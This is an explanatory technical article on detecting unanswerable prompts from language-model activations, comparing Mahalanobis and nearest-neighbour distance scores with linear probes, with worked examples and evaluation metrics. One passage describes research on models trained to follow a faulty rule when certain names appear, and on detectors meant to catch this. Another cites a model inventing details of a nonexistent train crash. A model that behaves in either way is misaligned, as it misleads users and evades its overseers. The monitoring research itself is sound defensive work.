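# Distance scores and linear probes on language model activations for detecting unanswerable prompts

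## What does it mean for a prompt to be unanswerable, and what is a detector asked to do?

An unanswerable prompt is one that has no supportable answer. For example, "What was the location of the event 'Delta Air train crash'?" is unanswerable because no such event is on record. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, made up the name by recombining pieces of real event names, and kept it because it appeared nowhere in a corpus of 3.4 billion documents. Google's language model Gemma 3 12B placed the crash in North Tarrytown, New York, and also called it the "North Tarrytown train disaster".

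A better response would have been to abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) counts any response that refrains from answering directly as abstention, including "I don't know" and replies that point out what is wrong with the question. One way to make a model abstain is to attach a detector that computes a score for each prompt from the model's internal state. If the score passes a threshold, the system withholds the answer. Distance scores measure how far the prompt's internal state is from those of familiar prompts, and they need no examples of unanswerable questions. Linear probes are simple classifiers trained on prompts labelled answerable or unanswerable.

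### Activations and token positions

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For example, one common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention mixes information from earlier tokens into each token's vector, so the vector for "bat" may lose its animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The model computes probabilities for the next token from the last layer, and it writes a response by repeating this procedure one token at a time.

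An activation, or hidden state, is the vector at one layer and one token position. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) studies Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers and vectors of 2,560 numbers. A twenty-token prompt produces 720 activations in this model, or about 1.8 million numbers. Many detectors read just one of the 720, so someone has to choose a layer and a position.

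Detectors usually use the activation at the end of the prompt, because each token's activation depends only on that token and those before it. Itai and colleagues pair the question "Who wrote the novel Starlight Reverie?", about an invented book, with the same question about *Pride and Prejudice*. The two prompts produce identical activations over the words "Who wrote the novel", because the title comes later. Only the last token's activation can draw on the whole prompt. The model also uses it to pick the first token of its response.

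Chat models wrap the user's text in a template, which puts a few template tokens between the question and the response. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) reads the activations at those tokens, while *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reads them at the last token of the question. Both methods work before the model has generated anything, so the system can abstain without generating an answer it would discard. They cannot detect a mistake the model makes partway through its answer, which is why some detectors read the activations of the response.

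### Kinds of unanswerable prompt

The oldest widely used test set, SQuAD 2.0, tests for answers missing from a passage. Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced it in *Know What You Don't Know*, combining an existing set of reading-comprehension questions with 53,775 new ones that the accompanying passage does not answer. For example, one question asks "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" about a passage on conservation law that mentions a 1937 treaty against hunting certain whales but never names it. A careless reader might answer with the Bald Eagle Protection Act, which the passage does name. The crowdworkers who wrote these unanswerable questions had to stay on the passage's topic and make sure that the passage contained a plausible wrong answer.

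In this setting, the label depends on both the passage and the question. Lavi and colleagues set it to 1 if the passage lacks the information needed to answer the question and 0 if it has it. The whaling treaty presumably has a name, so a different passage could make that question answerable. For this reason, Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, object to SQuAD 2.0 as a test of whether a model knows its own limits. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020), which annotates 800 unanswerable questions from two other datasets, has a category for questions whose answer was on the web, in an article that had not been retrieved.

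When a question rests on a false premise, no extra passage will supply the answer. *CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) collects questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. One user asked, "How exactly is current stored in power plants?" Power plants do not store current; the grid balances supply against demand from moment to moment. Yu and colleagues argue that such questions can be answered by correcting the false belief. *AbstentionBench* defines abstention broadly enough to include this correction, so the desired behaviour is the same under both views. *CREPE*'s labels are less clear-cut than those of SQuAD 2.0, because whether a question presupposes something is open to debate. Yu and colleagues brought in a third annotator whenever the first two disagreed.

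Questions about nonexistent entities include the Delta Air train crash and *Starlight Reverie*. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark of model fabrications, has a task of this kind, with prompts such as "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." Strictly, these questions have false premises too, because asking where a crash happened presupposes a crash. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) treat the *HalluLens* task that way in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* Separating them from other false premises is still useful in practice, because an invented entity puts a strange name into the prompt and a detector might react to the strangeness. In the power-plant question, every word is ordinary and refers to something real.

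The last kind of unanswerable prompt has no settled answer anywhere. Yin and colleagues gathered 1,032 such questions from sites like Quora for a dataset called SelfAware, keeping a question only if three annotators agreed that it was unanswerable. Some lack a scientific consensus, such as "Are we alone in the universe?" Others are subjective, such as whether one would rather go into space or to the bottom of the sea. The 2,337 answerable questions in SelfAware come from SQuAD and two other question-answering datasets. A detector could therefore do well on SelfAware by distinguishing speculative or subjective questions from trivia, without learning anything about answerability. CREPE largely avoids this problem because its sound and unsound questions come from the same forum.

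Kirichenko and colleagues distinguish six overlapping scenarios for unanswerable prompts, including questions whose answers have gone out of date and questions that leave out a needed detail. In one of their examples, a dog owner has a prescription for 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight.

### Answerability and correctness

A question is answerable if a model should attempt it, even if the model then gets it wrong. For example, Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues asked models, "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" The answer is England. A model that replied "Ireland" would be wrong, but the question would still be answerable. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, Wagner (2026) uses this distinction to sort cases into three groups: answerable questions that the model gets right, answerable questions that it gets wrong, and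 unanswerable questions.

The line between the first two groups depends on the model. A better model may know where Hungerford is, but no model can find the treaty's name in a passage that doesn't contain it. Looking up the answer or asking a stronger model can correct a wrong answer about Hungerford, while answering the dog owner requires asking for the dog's weight. The detector of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicts correctness, so its accuracy is not evidence about unanswerable prompts unless someone tests it on them. Conversely, accuracy on SelfAware is not evidence about predicting correctness, because its labels, as Wagner notes, record whether a determinate answer exists and not whether a given model can give it.

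Agnimo and colleagues distinguish responses that the supplied text does not support from responses that are factually wrong. If a model gives the real name of the 1937 treaty because it remembers it from training, the response is true, but under the rules of SQuAD 2.0 the model should still have abstained.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as unanswerable

A distance score measures how unfamiliar a prompt is, but an unfamiliar prompt can be answerable and a familiar one can be unanswerable. In the table below, "familiar" means similar to ordinary encyclopedia questions, with or without a passage.

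| | Answerable | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" | "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?", with a passage that does not name it |
| **Unfamiliar** | A question about the ransomware attack on Greenfield University, with the invented article that reports it | "I want to know more about animal Penapis lusitanica." |

The Greenfield article comes from *RepLiQA*, for which Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) commissioned about 18,000 documents on imaginary people, places and events so that no model could have seen the contents in training. Roughly a fifth of the questions have no answer in their document, and the rest can be answered from the text. A detector that rejects whatever looks new would reject these answerable questions along with the prompt about the made-up animal, and it would accept the treaty question.

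The table sorts prompts by how they look to a person. Their activations have to be measured, and a model might well represent the treaty question differently from its answerable neighbours. Familiarity also depends on how it is measured. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) decides whether an athlete, for example, counts as known by how accurately the model answers questions about the athlete's birthplace and teams. A distance score measures familiarity against a reference set of prompts or responses that the engineer has chosen to treat as normal. If that set held only legal passages, a question about a world-famous footballer would be familiar by the first standard but possibly remote by the second.

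*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) similarly argues that distance methods for image classifiers find inputs with unusual features, when the aim is to find inputs of a new kind. A network trained only to tell trucks from cars doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a dog, so its features for a dog may be close to those for a truck. The argument applies only partly to language models, because they learn from far broader material. But using a distance score to detect unanswerable prompts still assumes that the model's activations reflect the difference between answerable and unanswerable prompts, and that other differences don't obscure it.

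### Measuring a detector

An in-distribution test fits and tests the detector on data from the same source, for example on separate parts of SQuAD 2.0. Distribution shift is any difference between the fitting and test data in topic, format, task or kind of unanswerability. Real shifts tend to combine several of these differences. Going from SQuAD 2.0 to CREPE removes the passage, replaces crowdworkers' questions with those of curious forum users, and changes the reason questions are unanswerable from missing information to false belief. If a detector then fails, we can't tell from the failure alone which change caused it.

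The most common measure of accuracy is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the share of positive cases caught, here unanswerable prompts, against the share of negative cases wrongly flagged, at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. For example, if three unanswerable prompts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three answerable ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs. The unanswerable prompt scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Chance is 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

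AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't show whether a fixed threshold will still work when the scores shift. If a change of topic added 0.5 to all six scores, the AUROC would still be 0.89, but a system with its threshold at 0.5 would refuse every prompt. An AUROC also means little without knowing what counted as positive. Depending on the study, a positive may be an unanswerable prompt, a wrong answer or some anomaly in the model's behaviour.

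The prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR, asks how much the remaining answers improve as the system rejects more of the high-scoring cases. One plots the average quality of the retained answers at each rejection rate and takes the area under that curve. Agnimo and colleagues define the ratio by comparing this area with two others, one for rejection in random order and one for an oracle that always rejects the worst answers first:

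PRR = (area for the detector − area for random order) / (area for the oracle − area for random order)

A PRR of 1 means the detector matches the oracle, 0 means it does no better than random rejection, and a negative value means it does worse. Suppose the model answers all six prompts above, and each answer counts as 1 if the prompt was answerable and 0 if it was not. Average quality starts at 0.5 and stays there under random rejection. Averaged over retaining from one to six answers, quality is 0.75 for the detector and 0.81 for the oracle, which gives a PRR of 0.82. Unlike AUROC, PRR also accepts graded quality, such as the share of claims in a long answer that the evidence supports. This makes it a natural measure for studies of answer quality, but a high PRR in such a study reflects how well the detector ranked answers by quality, which may have nothing to do with whether the questions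 were answerable.

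## How do distance scores flag a prompt without labelled examples?

To build a reference set for a distance score, an encyclopedia publisher whose model answers readers' questions about its articles could collect 10,000 past questions, each with its article. Nobody has to mark any of them as answerable or unanswerable. The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a reference set, here the 10,000 past prompts.
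2. Run the model on each prompt and record the activation at one layer and one token position, such as the last token at layer 24 of 36.
3. Fit a description of where these activations lie. Depending on the score, this is a mean and a covariance matrix, or just the stored activations themselves.
4. Record a new prompt's activation at the same layer and position, and compute its distance from the reference activations.
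5. Flag the prompt if the distance exceeds a cutoff, such as the value that 95% of reference prompts stay below.

With the cutoff in step 5, the system will flag about 5% of ordinary prompts, provided that future prompts resemble the reference set. The publisher can't use the cutoff to estimate how many unanswerable prompts the system will catch, because no unanswerable prompts were used to set it. The publisher should compute the cutoff on past prompts left out of step 3, because the distances for prompts used in that step will be too small. This is most obvious for nearest-neighbour scores, where every stored prompt is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero.

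Researchers differ on which activation to record in step 2. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, average the final-layer activations over all input tokens. Averaging may dilute the effect of one strange name in a long prompt. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) describes a detector of off-topic prompts that uses the last token's activations at several evenly spaced layers. The detector also puts an instruction before every prompt to classify it as on-topic or off-topic, so the last token's activations can reflect that classification as well as the prompt's content.

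### Mahalanobis distance

The simplest distance score would be the ordinary distance from the mean of the reference set. But activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so a deviation that is routine in one direction may be extreme in another. Mahalanobis distance, which the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis published in 1936, corrects for this. If h is the new prompt's activation, μ the mean of the reference activations and Σ their covariance matrix, the squared distance is

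D²(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The covariance matrix contains the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates. Many papers leave out the square root and call D² the Mahalanobis distance, which doesn't change the order of the scores.

Suppose that each activation had two numbers instead of thousands, and that the reference set held five prompts, at (−3, −0.25), (−1, 0.75), (0, 0), (1, −0.75) and (3, 0.25). Their mean is (0, 0). The coordinates have variances of 4 and 0.25 and are uncorrelated, so the formula reduces to dividing each squared coordinate by its variance and adding the results. Two new prompts, at (2, 0) and (0, 2), are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance. The first has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4/4 = 1, which puts it one standard deviation from the mean. The second has a squared distance of 4/0.25 = 16, which puts it four standard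 deviations away. In a large reference set with these variances and a Gaussian (bell-curve) shape, 95% of prompts would have a squared distance below about 6. With that cutoff, the system would accept the first prompt and flag the second.

The formula also accounts for correlation. If both coordinates had a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, the point (1, 1) would have a squared distance of about 1.1, while (1, −1) would have 10. The second distance is larger because coordinates that normally rise together have moved in opposite directions. *ReMaD* (Bolluyt and Comaniciu, 2026) describes the calculation as ordinary distance after a transformation that removes the correlations and gives every direction a variance of 1.

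*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) applied this distance to the activations of image classifiers, to detect images from other datasets and images altered to fool the classifier. The method fits a separate mean for each class of image, such as cats or trucks, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes, and scores a new image by its distance to the closest mean. Prompts to a language model don't come sorted into classes, so Ren, Luo and colleagues fitted a single mean and covariance matrix to all the inputs in their reference set. They were looking for text from unfamiliar sources, such as chat transcripts given to a model trained to summarise BBC news.

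A single mean and covariance matrix describe the reference set well if it forms one roughly elliptical cloud. If the cloud isGaussian, D² equals −2 times the log of the probability density, plus a constant, so a higher score means a less probable activation. Real reference sets may have several clusters, as *Rainproof* (2022) found for the activations of translation models. Suppose half of the publisher's questions were about law, with activations around (−5, 0), and half about medicine, with activations around (5, 0). The mean would be (0, 0), so a new prompt there would get the lowest possible score even though the reference set has no prompts there.

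Differences in the length of the activation vectors can also distort the score. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found that they made the detector less accurate in image models, and proposed normalising the vectors before computing the score.

Activations often have thousands of dimensions, and the covariance matrix Σ can be inverted only if the reference set has more prompts than the activation has dimensions. Even then, directions with almost no variance can make the score noisy. Common fixes are to add a small constant to every variance or to drop the directions that vary least.

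### Relative Mahalanobis distance

A prompt can be far from the reference set for reasons that have little to do with what makes that set distinctive. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) broke the distance down by direction for an image classifier shown unfamiliar kinds of object. The unfamiliar images stood out in the 120 directions in which the reference images varied most. In the remaining directions, familiar and unfamiliar images had similar distances, which made up so much of the total that they obscured the difference.

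The solution that Ren, Fort and colleagues proposed was to fit a second mean μ₀ and covariance matrix Σ₀ to a broad background set and subtract the distance to it:

RMD(h) = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) − (h − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (h − μ₀)

The score is a prompt's distance from the reference set minus its distance from a background set. A negative score means that the prompt fits the reference set better than the background, and a positive score means the reverse. In directions where the two sets look alike, the two distances nearly cancel. Subtracting the background distance raised the AUROC in the image experiment from 0.75 to 0.81, using the classifier's whole training set as the background, with classes ignored. For summarisation, Ren, Luo and colleagues used C4, a large collection of web text, as the background.

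In the two-dimensional example, suppose that the background, web text, also has its mean at (0, 0), with a variance of 16 in the first coordinate and 0.25 in the second. The prompt at (0, 2) has a squared distance of 16 from both the reference set and the background, so its relative distance is 0. A prompt at (4, 0) has a squared distance of 4 from the reference set and 1 from the background, so its relative distance is 3. The relative distance therefore ranks (4, 0) as more unusual than (0, 2), the reverse of the order given by distance from the reference set alone.

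The subtraction helps if the second coordinate represents something irrelevant, such as odd punctuation, because it removes a false alarm. But an invented name like *Penapis lusitanica* may be as unusual in web text as among readers' questions, so the subtraction could remove the signal that the detector needs. The relative score assumes that both sets form single elliptical clouds and that the background contains the irrelevant variation but not the kind of prompt being sought. The exact choice of background may matter less. For translation, Ren, Luo and colleagues tried two web collections and got very similar results.

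If the two covariance matrices are equal, the squared terms cancel completely and leave

RMD(h) = 2(μ₀ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + constant

This is a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates, as in a linear classifier. Ren, Luo and colleagues trained such a classifier directly to separate the reference set from the background. The labels require no annotation because the set each text came from is already known, but they indicate only a text's source, not whether a question can be answered.

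### Nearest-neighbour score

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, avoided assuming any particular shape. They tested whether the activations of an image classifier were Gaussian within each class, and found that they were not. Their score keeps all the reference activations and measures the distance from the new one to its k-th closest:

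r_k(h) = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖, where z = h / ‖h‖

Here ‖h‖ is the length of the vector h, so z has length 1. The vector z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest reference activation after the same normalisation. In two dimensions, normalising would leave only the angle of each point, so the table below uses the raw coordinates of the five reference prompts.

| Reference prompt | Distance to (2, 0) | Distance to (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
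| (−3, −0.25) | 5.01 | 3.75 |
| (−1, 0.75) | 3.09 | 1.60 |
| (0, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| (1, −0.75) | 1.25 | 2.93 |
| (3, 0.25) | 1.03 | 3.47 |

With k = 2, the score is the second-smallest number in each column, which is 1.25 for (2, 0) and 2.00 for (0, 2). Mahalanobis distance gives the same order but a much larger gap, because it rescales directions by their variance. The nearest-neighbour score has an advantage in the law and medicine example, where a prompt at (0, 0) would stand out because it would be about 5 units from its nearest neighbours.

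With k = 1, one stray prompt in the reference set makes everything near it look familiar. A large k prevents this, but it makes legitimate prompts from small clusters look unfamiliar, because their k-th neighbour lies in another cluster. Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for one image dataset and k = 200 for another. The same cutoff also applies to crowded and sparse regions, so the method relies on the reference set being about equally dense everywhere. The local outlier factor, a variant, relaxes this requirement by comparing the density around a prompt with the density around its neighbours.

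### When unusual prompts lie close together

A larger distance counts as more suspicious under all of these scores, but a group of unusual prompts can have smaller distances than ordinary prompts do. In the example, four of the five reference prompts have a squared Mahalanobis distance of 2.5, and the fifth has 0. If every unanswerable prompt had an activation close to (1, 0), their squared distances would be about 0.25. They would then seem less suspicious than most of the reference prompts, even though their mean activation would differ from the reference mean.

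In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) observed this with hateful tweets, using nine features that summarise how activations change from layer to layer. The hateful tweets were centred farther from the reference mean than the ordinary tweets, but were more tightly clustered. Mahalanobis distance therefore ranked them as slightly more normal than ordinary tweets, with an AUROC of 0.44, while a linear classifier trained on labelled tweets reached 0.64 with the same features. The nearest-neighbour score had the same problem in irony detection. Most of Saghir's other tasks showed no reversal, and none involved unanswerable prompts, so it is unknown how often reversals would occur with such prompts.

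### How label-free is a distance score?

Distance scores can work without labelled prompts, but someone still has to choose the reference set. If 800 of the publisher's 10,000 past questions have no answer in their articles, those 800 help define what counts as normal, and similar questions will score as familiar. The publisher could have someone read all 10,000 and remove the 800, but this would also produce 800 labelled unanswerable prompts, which the publisher could use to train a probe.

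The reference set can also differ from later prompts in unintended ways. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer correctly when the prompt contained certain names and to follow a faulty rule when it contained others. Their detectors had to recognise when a model was using the faulty rule. The reference set held only easy questions with names from the first group, because people can check easy answers, and the test used hard questions. In a set of science questions, the right answer was "true" for over 99% of the easy ones and "false" for over 99% of the hard ones, so a hard question could look abnormal even when the model wasn't using the faulty rule.

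Length can have a similar effect. When Saghir matched spam and ordinary messages by length, the AUROC of one activation-based score fell from 0.92 to 0.53, so much of its apparent ability to detect spam came from a difference in length.

Some methods use labels to decide what enters the reference set. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (2025), Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues did this to detect low-quality answers. They argue that a language model's own training data would be a poor reference set because it is enormous and usually secret, and the model may handle parts of it badly. Instead, they had the model answer a set of training questions and kept only the activations from answers that were correct or good enough. On two of the datasets, this improved the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 compared with keeping all the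 activations. *LPDS* (2026) similarly compares a model's response to a reasoning problem with its correct responses to other versions of the same problem. Both methods need a person or program to grade the answers. Even a filtered reference set may not expose wrong answers, because wrong answers come from the same model as right ones and need not look atypical, as Agnimo and colleagues point out.

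Researchers can also use labels to tune the score. Lee and colleagues fitted weights on validation examples to combine the distances from several layers. Saghir used labelled examples to choose whether large or small distances should count as suspicious, and calls the result semi-supervised. Picking the layer or the value of k that best detects known unanswerable prompts would be the same kind of supervision.

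Other methods need labelled examples of both classes from the start. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) fits one mean to safe prompts and another to unsafe prompts, and flags any input that is far from both. It doesn't flag a prompt close to the unsafe mean, so a separate classifier has to catch it.

*Self-Knowledge Guided Retrieval Augmentation for Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses similar training questions to decide when a model should look something up. For each training question, Wang and colleagues compared the model's answers with and without passages retrieved from Wikipedia. They labelled the question "known" if the model did at least as well without the passages and "unknown" if the passages helped, and they discarded it if both answers were wrong. A new question takes its label from its k most similar training questions, with k between 3 and 10. It counts as known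 if the ratio of known to unknown neighbours is at least as high as the ratio in the whole training set. For example, if the training set has 600 known and 400 unknown questions, the threshold is 1.5, so a new question with three known neighbours out of five just counts as known. If the training set has 800 known and 200 unknown questions, the threshold is 4, and the same question counts as unknown.

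This method is a supervised classifier that uses distances. It doesn't measure unfamiliarity, because a question far from everything in the training set still has k nearest neighbours and gets a label. Wang and colleagues compared questions using a separate sentence encoder, not the activations of the model that answers them. Their labels indicate whether retrieval helps, so the results are not evidence about detecting unanswerable prompts.

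### Storage and running time

For Qwen3-4B, whose activations have 2,560 numbers each, Mahalanobis distance at one layer requires a covariance matrix of about 6.6 million numbers, or 26 megabytes at four bytes per number. The matrix stays the same size as the reference set grows. The relative version needs two such matrices. A nearest-neighbour score requires storing every reference activation, which takes about 100 megabytes for 10,000 prompts and 10 gigabytes for a million.

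Either score takes little computation compared with running the model. Mahalanobis distance needs roughly 6.6 million multiplications per prompt, while a model with 4 billion parameters performs about 80 billion to read a twenty-token prompt. Comparing a new activation with all 10,000 stored ones takes about 26 million multiplications. For much larger collections, Sun and colleagues note that approximate search methods take milliseconds even with billions of entries.

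A detector needs more memory and computation if it scores every token of the response at every layer. For Qwen3-4B, it would have to store 36 covariance matrices, which take up almost a gigabyte. Vazhentsev and colleagues found that their method, which does this scoring, increased running time by 5% to 8% on the models they tested, compared with 315% to 700% for methods that generate several answers and check whether they agree.

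## How does a linear probe use labels, and when does it disagree with a distance score?

Suppose the encyclopedia publisher does have someone pick out the 800 past questions that the articles don't answer. To train a linear probe, the publisher would add 800 answerable ones, record each prompt's activation at the same layer and token position, and look for a direction along which the two groups differ. The usual ways to find this direction are logistic regression and subtracting one group's mean activation from the other's. A new prompt's score is its position along that direction.

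### Logistic regression

Logistic regression gives each coordinate of the activation h a weight, adds up the weighted coordinates and a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability:

p(unanswerable | h) = σ(wᵀh + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A sum of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, a sum of 2 gives 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. For Qwen3-4B, the probe has 2,560 weights and one constant. Training chooses the values that minimise

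L = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 for an unanswerable prompt and 0 for an answerable one. The first part penalises confident mistakes. An unanswerable prompt adds 0.13 to the sum if the probe gives it a probability of 0.88, and 2.13 if the probe gives it 0.12. The weights usually start at zero, and the optimiser adjusts them repeatedly. At each step, an unanswerable prompt pulls the weights towards its activation and an answerable prompt pushes them away, in proportion to the error on that prompt.

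The second part, L2 regularisation, penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The penalty applies equally to all weights, so people usually rescale every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1 first. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) both follow this procedure, though neither is about unanswerable prompts.

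Training a probe also requires choosing a layer and token position. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) trained probes on 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions with passages. They used the last layer's activation at the first token of the response, which worked better than averaging over the whole response. As a control, they trained another probe on the model's input embeddings, the token vectors before the first layer. These vectors contain no information about the surrounding text, so they shouldn't reveal whether the passage answers the question.

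Later studies often use middle layers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, whose probes predict correctness, compare all the layers and train the final classifier on the one that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Their probes' predictive power levels off in the middle layers. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, chose a layer at 44% of each model's depth in advance. Averaged over three concepts, the AUROC there was within 0.004 of the best of ten depths. The exact layer may therefore matter little near the middle of a model. A publisher who tries all 36 layers should compare them on labelled prompts left out of both training and testing, because the best of 36 noisy results will overstate how well that layer works.

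### The difference-in-means direction

The difference-in-means direction requires no optimisation. It is the mean activation of the unanswerable prompts minus that of the answerable ones:

v = μ_U − μ_A

A new prompt's score is the projection of its activation onto v. The subtraction removes whatever the two groups have in common. If every unanswerable prompt had an answerable partner on the same topic and in the same format, topic and format would largely cancel out.

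However, the direction v ignores how much activations vary within each group. In the two-dimensional example, the answerable prompts had their mean at (0, 0), with variances of 4 and 0.25. Suppose the unanswerable prompts have the same variances and their mean at (2, 1). Then v = (2, 1) gives the first coordinate twice the weight of the second, but the means are one standard deviation apart in the first coordinate and two in the second. Dividing each difference in means by that coordinate's variance gives weights of (0.5, 4). If both groups are Gaussian, scoring prompts with these weights gives an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.81 for v.

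The general form of this correction is w = Σ⁻¹(μ_U − μ_A), the linear discriminant R. A. Fisher introduced in 1936. *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) notes that the difference in means is the special case in which activations vary equally in every direction.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) apply the correction only when they know the covariance of the data they want to classify, for example because those data come from the same source as the training data. This restriction matters because the covariance may change. Suppose a new source of questions raised the variance of the second coordinate from 0.25 to 4 without changing the means. The AUROC of the corrected weights would fall from 0.94 to 0.67, while that of v would fall only from 0.81 to 0.79.

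On data from the same source, the correction can make a large difference. Sadeghi and Becker computed a range of directions between the two extremes by adding a constant to every variance before inverting Σ. They tested how well these directions separated true from false answers and positive from negative reviews in three models. The best directions had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the plain difference in means.

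When the two groups are the same size and the penalty on large weights is very strong, the weights of a logistic regression probe become proportional to the difference between the groups' mean activations. With a weaker penalty, the weights also depend on how activations vary within each group.

### Selecting a direction by its effect on abstention

Lavi and colleagues use the difference in means to detect questions that a passage doesn't answer, and they choose the layer and token position by experiment. For each of four datasets, they had 1,200 training examples and 800 validation examples, half of them unanswerable. Their procedure has four steps:

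1. Compute v at every layer and at each template token between the question and the response.
2. For each validation prompt, add one of these vectors to the activation at its own layer and position, and let the model continue its computation.
3. Record the probability pᵢ that the model starts its response with "un", the first token of "unanswerable". The prompt tells the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage doesn't contain the answer.
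4. Repeat this for every candidate and keep the one with the highest average log-odds, (1/K) Σ log[pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)], where K is the number of validation prompts.

For example, a vector that raised the probability of "un" from 0.1 to 0.9 would raise the log-odds from −2.2 to 2.2. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the procedure selected layer 16 of 32 and the last template token for all four datasets. In Gemma 3 12B, it selected layer 26 or 27 of 48. To classify a new prompt, Lavi and colleagues leave its activation unchanged and project it onto the selected direction. Adding the scores from the two best directions hardly improved the results.

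The experiment tests whether a direction influences the response, which a correlation with the labels can't show. At the strongest setting Lavi and colleagues tried, adding the selected direction made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable prompts, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones. The direction evidently controls whether the models abstain, regardless of whether the prompt is answerable.

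A direction with a strong effect on the response isn't necessarily the best detector. For truthfulness and sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker found that the directions with the strongest effect were closer to the difference in means than the best detectors were. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) pairs ordinary maths questions with impossible ones, such as those requiring division by zero. It finds that the direction separating the two is poorly aligned with the direction for refusing unsafe requests, and that the models often answer the impossible questions anyway. A search based on refusals could miss such a direction. Lavi and colleagues reduce this risk by telling the model how to abstain. But they consider only one candidate for each layer and position, so their search can't find the covariance-corrected direction even where it would be the better detector.

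### How the probe and the distance score are related

Suppose that answerable and unanswerable activations have different means but the same covariance matrix Σ. Write D²_A(h) for a prompt's squared Mahalanobis distance to the answerable mean and D²_U(h) for its squared distance to the unanswerable mean. The difference is

D²_A(h) − D²_U(h) = (h − μ_A)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_A) − (h − μ_U)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_U)

Multiplied out, both distances contain the term hᵀΣ⁻¹h, which cancels. What remains is

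D²_A(h) − D²_U(h) = 2(μ_U − μ_A)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ h + μ_Aᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_A − μ_Uᵀ Σ⁻¹ μ_U

The last two terms are constants, so the difference is linear in h. Relative Mahalanobis distance is also linear in h when its two covariance matrices are equal.

If both groups are also Gaussian, the log-odds that a prompt is unanswerable are half this difference plus a constant that depends on how common unanswerable prompts are:

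log [p(unanswerable | h) / p(answerable | h)] = ½[D²_A(h) − D²_U(h)] + log(π_U / π_A)

Here π_U and π_A are the shares of unanswerable and answerable prompts. The right-hand side has the form wᵀh + b, with w = Σ⁻¹(μ_U − μ_A), so logistic regression approaches Fisher's direction as the amount of training data grows. Under these assumptions, no other score can have a higher AUROC. *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (2026) found that swapping one direction for the other barely changed its results, although it predicts larger differences when the classes are harder to separate.

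A probe therefore compares a prompt's distances to the answerable and unanswerable groups, while a distance score uses only the distance to the answerable group. The table shows four prompts from the two-dimensional example, with the unanswerable mean at (2, 1) and the two groups equal in size.

| Activation | D² to answerable mean | D² to unanswerable mean | Probability of being unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
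| (2, 0) | 1 | 4 | 0.18 |
| (0, 2) | 16 | 5 | 0.996 |
| (0, −2) | 16 | 37 | 0.00003 |
| (21, −2) | 126 | 126 | 0.5 |

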